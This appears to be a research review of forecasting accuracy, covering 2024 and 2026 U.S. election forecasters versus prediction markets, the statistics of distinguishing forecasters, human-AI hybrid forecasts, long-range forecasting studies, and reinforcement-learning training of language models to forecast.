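Polls looked like the better method after 2012, and fundamentals did after 2020. Over all four elections their errors were almost the same, 1.0 points for the polls and 0.9 for the fundamentals. The comparison slightly favours the fundamentals, because their figure comes from averaging 10 to 16 forecasts, which cancels some of their errors. The same kind of average missed by 5 points in 2000.

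Donald Trump won the presidency in 2024, and many people credited Polymarket and Kalshi, the two largest election markets, with predicting his win. But according to Good Authority, a politics website, Joshua Clinton and TzuFeng Huang of Vanderbilt University found that a smaller exchange, PredictIt, had a better record. They analysed more than 2,500 political markets from the last five weeks of the campaign, and 93% of those on PredictIt predicted the outcome better than chance, against 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket. These figures don't rank the exchanges reliably if the exchanges listed different contracts. However, even identical contracts had different prices on different exchanges, and at most one of those prices can have been the true probability.

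Morris, who built the 2024 model at FiveThirtyEight, a forecasting site then owned by ABC News, says that its House and Senate forecasts beat all the prediction markets in third-party tests. The model gave Trump about a 30% chance of winning the popular vote, and two prediction markets gave him about 25%. Trump won it, so the model scored 0.49 on that question and the markets 0.56, where lower is better and a 50% forecast would have scored 0.25.

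### The 2026 midterms

Just before the 2026 midterms, the main forecasters all favoured Democrats to win the House, and most favoured them to win the Senate. The table gives the final forecasts and Brier scores from *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election* (Morris, 2026). Silver Bulletin is the website of Nate Silver, who founded FiveThirtyEight.

| Forecaster | Democrats win House | Brier score | Democrats win Senate | Brier score |
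|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiftyPlusOne | 98% | 0.0003 | 79% | 0.043 |
| Silver Bulletin | 96% | 0.0016 | 82% | 0.032 |
| Polymarket | 94.5% | 0.003 | 76% | 0.056 |
| Kalshi | 94% | 0.004 | 75.5% | 0.060 |

These scores only rank the forecasters by how confident they were in the Democrats. If Republicans had kept the House, the order in that column would have reversed, and FiftyPlusOne would have come last with a score of about 0.96. Morris also reports that FiftyPlusOne's forecast of who would control each chamber beat Kalshi's on all 95 days from August 1. But every daily forecast was about the same two outcomes, so a forecaster who was slightly more optimistic about Democrats all autumn would win every day.

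*Forecasting the 2026 US Midterms* (Scott, 2026) describes a special issue of a political science journal in which all 12 forecasts predicted that Democrats would win the House, and most predicted that Republicans would narrowly win the Senate.

Scores on individual races contain more information, but the results conflict. *Polymarket vs FLIPR House predictions* (McClure, 2026) compared Polymarket with Silver Bulletin's model in 415 districts on the day before the election. Polymarket scored 0.0249 and the model 0.0285, where lower is better. The gap was about 1.5 standard errors, and McClure calls Polymarket's advantage real for this contest but not decisive. The two scores differed by less than 0.001 in 289 districts, so the comparison depends mostly on the other 126.

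The *New York Times* scored the forecasters' accuracy. According to Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026), it found that markets did no better than forecasts for most of the race but did better near the end, when the polls had become stale. Morris (2026) reports in *The New York Times finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster* that the same analysis put FiftyPlusOne ahead of the markets and other models over the whole campaign. A day earlier, Morris's own scoring on six measures had put Silver Bulletin first and FiftyPlusOne second.

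Good Judgment, which did the scoring itself, reports in *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) that its superforecasters scored better than Polymarket on 16 races (0.086 versus 0.101). Alaska had not finished counting, but the superforecasters would have led whichever candidate won there.

Five races account for the whole lead.

| Senate race | Superforecasters, Democrat wins | Polymarket, Democrat wins | Superforecasters' gain in squared error |
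|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 52% | 43% | 0.095 |
| South Carolina | 30% | 26% | 0.058 |
| Ohio | 85% | 74% | 0.045 |
| Michigan | 84% | 75% | 0.037 |
| Kansas | 55% | 53% | 0.018 |

The gains add up to 0.253, slightly more than the superforecasters' total lead of 0.24 across all 16 races. Democrats won all five, and the superforecasters had given the Democrat a better chance in each than the market had. The scores would look the same whether the superforecasters judged five states more accurately than the market or were right about one thing, the size of the national swing to the Democrats.

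Ordinary readers could also beat a model. *Prediction game results*, from the election website Call the Map, gives provisional scores for 54 people who entered the site's contest. Thirty-one of them outscored the site's own forecast. The average of all the entries also beat it, scoring 225 points to the forecast's 218 (higher is better).

### Chatbots and the midterms

The clearest public test of language models in 2026 collected calls but no probabilities, so the models' forecasts can't be given Brier scores. In *I Asked Ten AIs to Call the Midterms*, Wheeler (2026) had ten chatbots, including Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, name the winner of each chamber two weeks before the election. When they could read polls, betting markets and Wheeler's own model, all ten correctly called both chambers for the Democrats. Without that material, six said Republicans would keep the Senate.

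The chatbots' unanimous success is therefore mostly evidence that the polls and markets were right. It is also closer to one correct forecast than to ten, because the chatbots all drew on the same few sources. Some of the academic forecasts in the journal issue that Scott describes used "synthetic personas", which are AI stand-ins for voters. FiftyPlusOne excludes AI-generated polls from its averages because it considers them predictions without a track record.

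### How many elections would it take?

Suppose a party's true chance of winning is 70% in every election. One forecaster always says 70% and a rival always says 55%. When the party wins, their Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.09 and 0.2025, so the better forecaster leads by 0.1125. When it loses, the scores are 0.49 and 0.3025, and the better forecaster trails by 0.1875. The average lead is 0.7 × 0.1125 − 0.3 × 0.1875, or 0.0225 points per election. But the lead in any one election has a standard deviation of about 0.14, six times as large.

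After *n* elections, the average lead has a standard error of 0.14/√*n*. The expected lead reaches 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance, after about 143 elections, or more than 500 years of presidential elections. Even then, the better forecaster's measured lead would reach that threshold only about half the time, because luck would often make it smaller than expected. Raising the chance to 80% would take about 290 elections.

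A smaller gap between forecasters takes far longer to detect. If one forecaster gives the true chance, *q*, and the other is off by *d*, telling them apart takes about 15.4 × *q*(1 − *q*)/*d*² elections, so halving the gap quadruples the number needed. Silver Bulletin gave Democrats an 82% chance of winning the Senate and FiftyPlusOne gave them 79%. If one of them was exactly right, and the same situation recurred every two years, it would take more than 5,000 years to show which.

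Grimmer and colleagues reached similar conclusions. They imagined a world where the true probability is always 89%, the chance FiveThirtyEight gave Joe Biden in 2020, and a perfect forecaster who predicts exactly that. They calculated how long it would take for this forecaster to have a 95% chance of being ahead of a rival.

| Rival always says | Years until the perfect forecaster is probably ahead |
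|---|---|
| 50% | 28 |
| 70% | 100 |
| 80% | 492 |
| 85% | 2,588 |

This standard is easier to meet than statistical significance, because the better forecaster only has to be ahead. Under it, the 70% forecaster would need about 100 elections, or 400 years, to be reliably ahead of the one who says 55%. All these figures also assume that elections are independent and that the forecasters' skill doesn't change. Campaigns, pollsters and voters do change, which makes the wait longer.

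Even a short record can expose extreme overconfidence. In an article for the University of Virginia's Center for Politics, a modeller describes giving Hillary Clinton a 98% chance of winning in 2016. A loss would be 15 times as likely with a 70% chance of winning as with a 98% chance, so that single result counted heavily against the forecast. The modeller concluded that marketing such forecasts to the public was "at best a disservice".

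A market's other prices can put one bad miss in context. In August 2026 a candidate whom Kalshi gave a 95% chance lost a race in Wisconsin, and the company's founders replied, according to Fortune (2026), that "5% is not 0%". NOTUS's *Political Operatives Warn Campaigns* cites a *Washington Post* analysis of 2,000 primary-election markets, in which candidates given a 75% chance won about 75% of the time. The analysis supports the founders' defence because it shows that the prices were well calibrated, but it does not show that they were better than a good model's forecasts.

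### Do state and district races supply enough data?

A presidential election consists of separate contests in 50 states and Washington, DC, and a midterm has 435 House races. Forecast errors in those races are correlated, so the races provide less evidence about which forecaster is best than the same number of independent races would.

Grimmer and colleagues give a formula for the uncertainty in a forecaster's measured accuracy. If each of *T* elections has *N* races, σ² is the variance for a single race, and the errors in any two races in the same election have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the measured accuracy is

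σ²(1 − ρ)/(*NT*) + σ²ρ/*T*.

Adding races shrinks only the first term, while the second shrinks only with more elections. *N* races in one election therefore give as much information as *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) independent races. The table applies this formula to elections of two sizes.

| Correlation between errors | 51 races are worth | 435 races are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51 | 435 |
| 0.05 | 15 | 19 |
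| 0.20 | 4.6 | 5.0 |

With a correlation of 0.20, all 435 House races give barely more information than 51 states. McClure calculated the standard error as if the 415 districts were independent, although the three largest gaps between Polymarket and the model were all in North Carolina. Even a correlation of 0.01 between the gaps in different districts would more than double the standard error, reducing Polymarket's lead from 1.5 standard errors to about 0.7.

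Scoring forecasts state by state shortens the wait, though. Grimmer and colleagues simulated thousands of years of elections, treating FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model as the truth, including its correlations between states, and scored rival forecasts against it. It took between 14 and 22 elections, or 56 to 88 years, to distinguish the rivals from the true model using Brier scores on individual states. Using the average error in predicted electoral votes, it took more than 4,000 years to distinguish *The Economist*'s forecast from the true model.

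A forecaster can score better across the states and still be worse at forecasting who wins the presidency, because a few close states usually decide it. For example, a forecaster could be slightly more accurate in 40 safe states but slightly less accurate in Pennsylvania.

FiftyPlusOne's model uses roughly 100,000 past errors, one for each seat in each week of every campaign since 2006, to estimate how wrong forecasts can be. But it sets the chance of an extreme miss as if it had far fewer observations, because, as Morris writes, "we have only watched about ten elections actually happen".

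## When does combining people and models beat either alone?

It may take centuries to learn which election forecaster is best, but people can combine several forecasts instead of choosing one. PollyVote does this for elections, with equal weights. Combinations of people and machines have a more mixed record. Averaging separate human and machine forecasts tends to help when the two are about equally good. When people see a machine's answer and then decide for themselves, they usually do worse than the better of the two would have alone.

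Researchers have tested four main kinds of hybrid:

- **Averaging:** people and a model forecast separately, and software averages the results.
- **Advice:** people see a model's forecast, or discuss the question with a chatbot, before giving their own.
- **Weighting:** a model decides how much each person's forecast should count.
- **Override:** a model's forecast stands unless a person changes it.

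SAGE, the system from IARPA's competition, used the first three together, which made it hard to trace its gain to any one of them.

### Why averaging helps

Suppose a person gives an event probability *a* and a model gives it *b*, and the outcome *y* is 1 or 0. The error of their average is (*a* − *y*)/2 + (*b* − *y*)/2. Squaring this gives the average's Brier score:

¼(*a* − *y*)² + ¼(*b* − *y*)² + ½(*a* − *y*)(*b* − *y*).

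The disagreement between the two forecasts, *a* − *b*, is also the difference between their errors, so

(*a* − *b*)² = (*a* − *y*)² + (*b* − *y*)² − 2(*a* − *y*)(*b* − *y*).

Solving the second equation for the product (*a* − *y*)(*b* − *y*) and substituting it into the first gives

Brier score of the average = ½[(*a* − *y*)² + (*b* − *y*)²] − ¼(*a* − *b*)².

The average of a person's and a model's forecasts has a Brier score equal to the mean of their two scores minus a quarter of the squared difference between the forecasts. If the person forecasts 90%, the model forecasts 50% and the event happens, their scores are 0.01 and 0.25, with a mean of 0.13. The average forecast of 70% scores 0.09, which is 0.04 lower.

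The 70% forecast still does worse than the person's 90%. On a single yes-or-no question, an average can never beat the better of two forecasts, because it lies between them and the outcome is either 0% or 100%. It can beat both only over many questions, if the person is closer on some and the model on others.

### When the average beats the better partner

Over many questions, averaging a person's forecasts with a model's beats the better of the two only if their mean squared disagreement, *D*, is more than twice the gap between their Brier scores, *G*. The averaged forecast scores *D*/4 better than the mean of their two scores, which is *G*/2 worse than the better score. With a gap of 0.02, *D* must exceed 0.04, so the two must typically disagree by more than 20 percentage points. With a gap of 0.01, just over 14 points is enough. If they are equally accurate, any disagreement makes the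 average better than both.

Unequal weights make it easier for a combination to beat the stronger partner. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) derives the best weight for a model when a forecast from another source is already available. In the notation used here, the weaker partner's best weight is ½ − *G*/(2*D*), and the combination beats the stronger partner by (*D* − *G*)²/(4*D*). Giving the weaker partner some weight therefore helps whenever *D* exceeds *G*, which is half the disagreement that an equal average needs. With a gap of 0.02 and a typical disagreement of 20 points, an equal average only ties with the stronger partner, but giving the weaker one 25% of the weight improves the score by 0.0025.

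The formulas closely match the result for AIA Forecaster, Bridgewater's system. It scored 0.0152 worse than the prediction market and got a third of the weight in the combined forecast. If that was the best weight, the formulas imply that the system and the market typically disagreed by about 21 percentage points and that their combined score should have been 0.1055. The reported score was 0.106.

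A forecaster can learn the best weights for combining human and model forecasts only from resolved questions. When few questions have resolved, simple weights may be safer, as they were for SAGE.

### Tests of averaging

Tiwari and colleagues tested their method on 4,974 resolved questions, most of which already had a forecast from a market or a crowd. They asked four open models from OpenAI's gpt-oss and Meta's Llama families for separate forecasts, without a news search. The best model scored 0.0946, much worse than the existing forecasts, which scored 0.0757 after a correction for calibration. Combining all the models with the existing forecasts still improved on the existing forecasts' score by 3.35%, to 0.0732.

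The models helped most where few people had taken part. They received about 20% of the weight in the quarter of market and crowd questions with the fewest participants, but only 3% in the quarter with the most. The gain from adding models was close to zero on Polymarket.

Independence also mattered, as the value of combining the models with the existing forecast fell by about half when the models saw that forecast before answering. The test was a backtest, so leakage is possible, although every model's training ended at least 31 days before the forecast date. On 1,173 later questions, the gain was similar but not statistically significant.

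COVID-19 forecasting suited averaging because people and computational models were good at predicting different things. *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* reports that a small crowd's forecasts had 11% less error than the combined models' on cases two weeks ahead, but 26% more on deaths. Deaths follow cases after a delay, so a model can predict them partly from cases already reported.

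In *Chimeric forecasting* (2022), McAndrew, Codi and colleagues asked two crowds each month from January to June 2021 to forecast US COVID-19 cases and deaths two or three weeks ahead. They then combined the crowds' answers with forecasts from computational models. The combination beat the models alone on cases and did about as well on deaths. The crowds therefore seem to have added information about cases, though six monthly rounds in one epidemic are a small sample.

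People can also supply one input to a model instead of a finished forecast, as they do in Human Forest when they choose which past trials to count. In the summer of 2021, Bosse, Abbott and colleagues asked people to forecast COVID-19's reproduction number in the UK, the average number of people each infected person infects (*Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK*, 2023). A simulation turned their answers into forecasts of cases and deaths. These were about as good as people's direct forecasts for cases but worse for deaths.

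A similar method worked better for influenza. An American study, also titled *Chimeric Forecasting* (2024), trained an epidemic model on hospital data plus people's forecasts of when the season would peak and how high. The model made better long-term forecasts than a version trained on hospital data alone, and it predicted the peak better than the people's combined forecast.

### Showing people a model's answer

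The broadest evidence on people working with AI comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 standard deviations.

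| Experiments | Pair compared with the better partner (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Decisions between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating open-ended content | +0.19 (not significant) |
| AI better than people alone | −0.54 |
| People better than AI alone | +0.46 |

Most of these tasks were not forecasts of future events, though forecasting is more like choosing between fixed options than creating content. The comparison is also slightly biased against the pairs, because luck partly decides which partner does better in an experiment, so the better partner's score tends to overstate its ability.

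*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an update by the same researchers, suggests that newer AI has not changed the pattern. AI agents searched for and analysed experiments with generative AI, and found 420 suitable papers by October 2026. Human-AI pairs did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects, because most experiments did not test the AI alone. Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, although other features of those experiments could explain this.

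For *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger, Park and colleagues asked 991 people in November 2023 to forecast six quantities about five weeks ahead, such as the number of migrants reaching Europe by sea. One group could consult GPT-4 Turbo instructed to reason like a superforecaster. A second group could consult a "noisy" version instructed to be overconfident and ignore base rates. The control group had an older, weaker chatbot that gave no forecasts.

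Average error was 24% lower with the superforecaster version than in the control group, and 28% lower with the noisy one. The noisy version's larger gain is surprising, because its own forecasts were worse on all six questions. One question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network, seems to explain it. Many people gave answers that were far too low, perhaps because they confused computing power with the price of a bitcoin, and the noisy assistant led people to give much higher numbers. Without that question, the superforecaster version cut error by 41% and the noisy one by 29%.

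The noisy assistant could still make a crowd's combined forecast less accurate. With the Bitcoin question excluded, its users had smaller individual errors than the control group, but their median forecasts had about twice as much error (0.28 against 0.15). This is probably because the control group's errors partly cancelled out, while the assistant pushed its users in the same direction.

The experiment had no group without a chatbot, so it did not measure how much a good assistant helps compared with having none. The improvement over the control group also does not show that assisted people beat GPT-4 Turbo alone.

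The pilot study *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) also tested models without people. Volunteers in Berkeley, California, worked in teams of three on Polymarket questions that resolved between November 2025 and January 2026, but each person made their own forecast. Some teams used one of four models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro. Ming later grouped the members of those teams by how they had used the model.

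| Forecaster | Number of people | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| People who mostly adopted the model's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| People who used the model to check their own guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the model | 9 | 0.038 |
| The four models alone, on average | | 0.055 |
| Polymarket price | | 0.035 |

The 42 people with access to AI averaged a score of about 0.136, only slightly better than people without it and far worse than the models alone. Ming emphasises the nine who reasoned with the model and outscored every model alone, but another nine, who used it to check their own guesses, would have done better by answering 50% every time.

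The groups are too small to show that one way of working causes better forecasts. Ming did not assign people to these styles, and those who reasoned back and forth also scored higher on tests of curiosity, intellectual humility and reasoning. Because teammates worked together, nine people provide less evidence than nine independent forecasters would.

### Over-reliance and algorithm aversion

In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 review, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. The AI alone was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. On the hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and people with the AI 69%. On the birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the AI 90%.

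Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. People who are worse at the task often override the AI when it is right and follow it when it is wrong. If so, letting people override the AI would help least where the AI is strongest.

*Cognitive Performance Under AI Advice* describes two ways people misjudge advice. Over-reliance means accepting faulty advice despite evidence against it, and under-reliance means rejecting useful advice without a good reason. Someone who always trusts a model, or never does, will often make one of these mistakes.

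Algorithm aversion is a form of under-reliance. *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo* reports, from earlier research, that people sometimes abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it forecasts better than people do. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* attributes this partly to people expecting machines to be perfect. People tend to blame a colleague's error on circumstances but treat a machine's error as a sign that the whole system is faulty. This is especially harmful in forecasting, because one in five of even a perfectly calibrated model's 80% forecasts will be wrong.

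Giving people slight control over an algorithm's output makes them more willing to use it. But they may make good forecasts worse, so a limit on the size of their changes is sensible.

Some experiments find that people prefer algorithms to human advisers, particularly outside their own expertise. In two experiments in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, however, people took longer to judge advice from AI than from a person, and in one of them they agreed with the AI's advice less often on difficult cases. *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams* found that human advisers had more social influence than the AI when both were equally reliable, but not when the advisers' accuracy varied.

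People can also be right to give a model little weight. The SAGE users whom Abeliuk and colleagues studied mostly kept to their own view, and volunteers in the 2018 trial generally forecast better than the models did.

### Letting a model weight people

Software can also improve a crowd's forecast without making its own. In *Machine learning augmentation reduces prediction error in collective forecasting*, Gruen, Mattingly and colleagues trained a random forest on trades in Almanis, an online prediction market. The model used 43 features, such as a trader's past accuracy and how often they made small updates, to estimate how likely each trade was to be among the most accurate fifth. The software then gave the better-rated trades more weight in the combined forecast.

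The software rated trades instead of people because a list of the best traders would miss many good trades and include many bad ones. Almost all traders (92%) made at least one trade that the software rated highly, but a typical trader made such trades in only about half of their markets.

The weighted forecast did best when it clearly differed from the ordinary market. In one set of Almanis markets, the two predicted opposite outcomes in 84 cases, and the weighted forecast was right in 65. For COVID-19 questions, Gruen and colleagues report that it was right in 26 of 33 such cases, but they also give its success rate as 72.7%, which would be 24 of 33.

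The method helped less overall than in these cases. Across all the COVID-19 markets, weighting raised the AUC by only 0.38 percentage points because the two forecasts were usually close. The trade ratings were also less accurate outside Almanis. The AUC for identifying the best trades was 0.59 on 103 markets about scientific replications, compared with 0.84 on Almanis markets that the model had not seen.

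### Do top forecasters gain from current models?

Good Judgment says superforecasters and AI forecast best together. Its article *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) says the company has consistently argued for "Superforecasters plus AI, not one or the other". The article cites no test comparing this combination with superforecasters alone and AI alone.

However, Good Judgment also says that 100 superforecasters beat hybrid systems that combined machine learning with forecasts from more than 1,000 people. This suggests that forecasters' skill can matter more than adding machine learning, but it does not show whether the superforecasters would have done even better with it.

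Metaculus' tournaments are suitable for studying this because professionals and bots forecast the same questions separately. If *r* is the natural log of the ratio between two forecasters' probabilities for the true outcome, the log score of their average forecast beats the mean of their scores by about 100 × *r*²/8 points. In spring 2026 the gap between the professional and bot teams' scores had a standard deviation of about 18 points per question, so averaging their forecasts might have gained roughly 0.4 points per question over the mean of their scores.

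To beat the professionals, the average must gain more than half their lead. They led by 1.25 points in spring, so the average would probably have finished about 0.2 points behind them. In summer, Wilson found a lead of only 0.26 points, so with the same spread the average would have finished about 0.3 points ahead. Confirming an advantage that small would take several thousand questions.

People and models may not stay this close in skill. In August 2026 de Neufville wrote that AI forecasters were close to human performance, a year after writing that they could not compete with the best people. Schoenegger and colleagues warn that human help may matter only for a time. They cite chess, where they say a human partner made a key difference from about 1994 to 2004, before computers became much stronger than people. By the formula above, human forecasts should get no weight once their score trails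 the model's by more than the mean squared disagreement.

### Where hybrids won, tied and lost

| Hybrid | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Markets and crowds averaged with language models (Tiwari and colleagues) | Existing forecast, the better partner | Won by 3.35% |
| Market price averaged with AIA Forecaster | Market, the better partner | Won, 0.106 against 0.111 |
| PollyVote, 1992 to 2012 | Each component method | Won on average |
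| Crowds averaged with COVID-19 models (McAndrew and colleagues) | Models alone | Won on cases, tied on deaths |
| SAGE, 2019 | Crowd without models | Won by 10%, mostly for other reasons |
| Trades weighted by machine learning (Gruen and colleagues) | Ordinary market | Won, slightly overall and clearly when the two disagreed |
| People advised by GPT-4 Turbo (Schoenegger and colleagues) | People with a weaker chatbot | Won by 24% to 28% |
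| People's reproduction-number forecasts fed to a simulation (Bosse and colleagues) | People's direct forecasts | Tied on cases, lost on deaths |
| People and trading programs in replication markets (Chakravorti and colleagues) | People alone | Lost on 15 claims |
| Experiments to mid-2023, mostly decisions (Vaccaro and colleagues) | The better partner | Lost by 0.23 standard deviations |
| Experiments with generative AI (Vaccaro and colleagues) | The better partner | Lost by 0.35 standard deviations |
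| Volunteers with AI on Polymarket questions (Ming) | Models alone | Lost on average, though nine people won |

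## Does skill on quick questions carry over to slow ones?

Nobody has yet shown that the best short-range forecasters, human or machine, are also the best over decades. Many decisions depend on slow questions, such as whether a country will build nuclear weapons within 25 years, yet almost every contest scores questions that resolve within months. ForecastBench asks for some forecasts ten years ahead, but it began in 2024, so its longest completed forecasts span little more than two years. The few long-range studies found skill in some subjects and not in others.

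### When experience produces skill

Daniel Kahneman was known for documenting errors of intuition and Gary Klein for studying firefighters and others whose intuition works well, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) they agreed on two conditions for trusting a professional's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to offer reliable cues, and the person must have had the chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses in newborn intensive care units meet both conditions, and some can spot a dangerous infection before it shows up in blood tests. Stock pickers don't meet the conditions, because share prices already reflect any useful public information.

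Skill in one part of a job may not extend to another. Weather forecasters, for instance, predict temperature better than hail. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and consider it normal. Intelligence analysts may get plenty of feedback on short-term judgments, but feedback on long-term ones is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". Success with short-term judgments can make them overconfident about long-term ones.

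Language models need regular patterns to forecast well, just as people do, because the regularity is in the events being forecast. A model may pick up weaker patterns than people can, and Kahneman and Klein expected algorithms to do better where cues are faint. But they said an algorithm also needs a measurable outcome, a body of similar cases and conditions that are unlikely to change. Slow, unusual questions often lack all three.

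The learning condition is harder to judge. A model trained on thousands of market questions has had clear feedback on questions like who will win next month's election, but none on whether a state will still exist in 25 years. Its training text describes many states that broke up, but the people who wrote those accounts already knew the outcome. Only testing can show whether this training produces skill on slow questions.

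### Forecasts over 25 years

Kahneman and Klein thought long-term political forecasting was practically impossible, and cited Tetlock's early results as evidence. Tetlock later found an exception. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts that Tetlock collected from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years, and the 1997 group also forecast border changes and secessions. The table shows Brier scores averaged over the three periods, with lower scores being better.

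| Subject | Specialists | Other forecasters | Overall rate of change, given for every case |
|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 0.034 | 0.057 | about 0.08 |
| Border changes and secessions | 0.097 | 0.092 | about 0.13 |

Specialists in nuclear proliferation clearly beat the others, but specialists in border disputes did not. One explanation Tetlock and colleagues consider is that scientists understand how to build a bomb much better than why states break apart. Errors also grew about 2.5 times as fast with each extra year on the border questions as on the nuclear ones.

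The specialists' lead on proliferation has a p-value below 0.001, but that overstates the evidence. The test treats 126 combinations of country and period as separate cases, while only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers. Pakistan tested its bombs in 1998, a year after the second set of forecasts. Because the forecasts were cumulative, anyone who foresaw those tests earned credit at 5, 10 and 25 years. Some of the apparent 25-year skill is therefore skill at forecasting one year ahead. The researchers had also picked slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance.

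Knowing who forecasts better may not help with the longest questions. In 1997 the proliferation specialists gave an 11% chance of nuclear war within 25 years, and the others gave 18%. Their estimates for war within 100 years were nearly the same, at 40% and 42%, so trusting the specialists more would barely change a reader's view of the risk by 2097. The specialists' record was also fragile, because if a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, they would have scored worse than the others on that question, 0.85 against 0.73.

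### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In a larger study, the Forecasting Research Institute wanted to test whether people who are more accurate on quick questions hold particular views about distant ones. From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and domain experts forecast threats such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI. Of the study's 172 questions, 38 near-term ones had resolved by mid-2025.

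The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate on those questions, and that both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat either of two simple rules, predicting no change or extending the current trend. The participants' median forecast was much better than the typical individual's, but it also did not beat the trend rule.

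Superforecasters and domain experts both badly underestimated AI progress, giving average chances of 9.7% and 24.6% to the results that AI systems achieved on four benchmarks. An AI system reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%. The four errors are closer to one piece of evidence than to four, because all of them depended on how fast AI improved.

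The experts did better on AI partly because they expected more change, but the same tendency hurt them on climate technology. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters predicted $4.50 and the actual cost was $7.50. The groups tied overall but differed by subject, so the overall result depended partly on the mix of questions.

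Forecasts of AI progress over a single year have been better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast was close on most benchmarks. For FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, the median forecast was 40% and the actual score was 40.7%. The median forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, was 20 points too low.

The Institute also compared participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so the more accurate forecasters did not give consistently higher or lower estimates. Nobody knows the answers to the long-term questions yet, so this result doesn't show that accurate short-run forecasters will do badly on them. The test could also have missed a weak link, because a score on 38 questions is a noisy measure of skill. If half the variation in scores were luck,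 a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as about 0.2.

The next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and domain experts gave it 9%.

### How language models learn to forecast

Five resolved trials did little to improve cancer specialists' forecasts, but a language model can practise on thousands of resolved questions. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a fairly small model on 10,000 questions from Polymarket, and later added 100,000 software-generated questions. The model reads a question and news headlines from before the forecast date, then gives several answers. Software scores each answer by its negative Brier score, and training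 makes the better-scoring answers more likely.

On 1,265 later questions, the best version scored 0.190 (lower is better), ahead of OpenAI's much larger o1 at 0.202 but well behind the market price at 0.151. So training on outcomes works, at least for questions from the same source.

Training can also produce overconfidence. Suppose an event has an 80% chance, and the model answers 80% once and 90% once. If the event happens, the 90% answer scores better by 0.03, and if it doesn't, that answer scores worse by 0.17. On average, the 80% answer scores better. But GRPO, a common training method, rescales the scores on each question to the same spread, which makes the small gains count as much as the large losses. Since the 90% answer scores better four times out of five, training then pushes the model towards 100%. With this rescaling, 39.3% of the forecasts that Turtel and colleagues collected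 were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without it.

Outcome-based training favours questions that resolve quickly. To avoid leakage, developers need outcomes that come after the model's original training data ends but before the new training starts. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) started from a model released in July 2025 and used forecast dates from August 2025 to February 2026, so no training question could resolve more than about seven months after its forecast.

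Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) thought waiting for events was too slow, so in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* they used software to write about 52,000 questions from news articles that already contained the answers. This solves the shortage of questions, but the forecasts are still short-range because the model received news from as late as a month before each event. The training system in *FutureWorld* (2026) learned from real outcomes on eight consecutive days, which best suits fast-moving events.

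Training only on resolved questions can also bias a model's forecasts on slow ones. Suppose 100 questions ask whether something will happen by 2030, and ten of the events happen in the first year. Those ten questions resolve Yes, while the other 90 stay open. A model trained at the end of that year would learn from those ten alone that such events always happen. To avoid this bias in their test, Turtel and colleagues kept only questions whose scheduled closing dates had passed when they built it.

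### Does the training transfer?

The gains carry over to other collections of short-range questions. Ye and colleagues trained their model on Polymarket questions and tested it on the separate FutureX benchmark. Its score there improved from 0.612 to 0.528 on the older Brier scale, which runs from 0 to 2. Giving every answer the same chance scored 0.680. Both tests covered March to May 2026, so they show that the gains carry over to new questions, but not whether they carry over to longer horizons.

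Chandak and colleagues found that training on forecasts also improved calibration on general-knowledge and science tests, which don't involve forecasting. Yet training only on questions with free-form answers, such as a person's name, did not improve the model's forecasts on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Adding some yes-or-no questions to the training fixed this. Changing a question's form can therefore matter as much as changing its subject. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) likewise reports that accuracy varies with topic and wording, and that news articles help models on some topics and mislead them on others.

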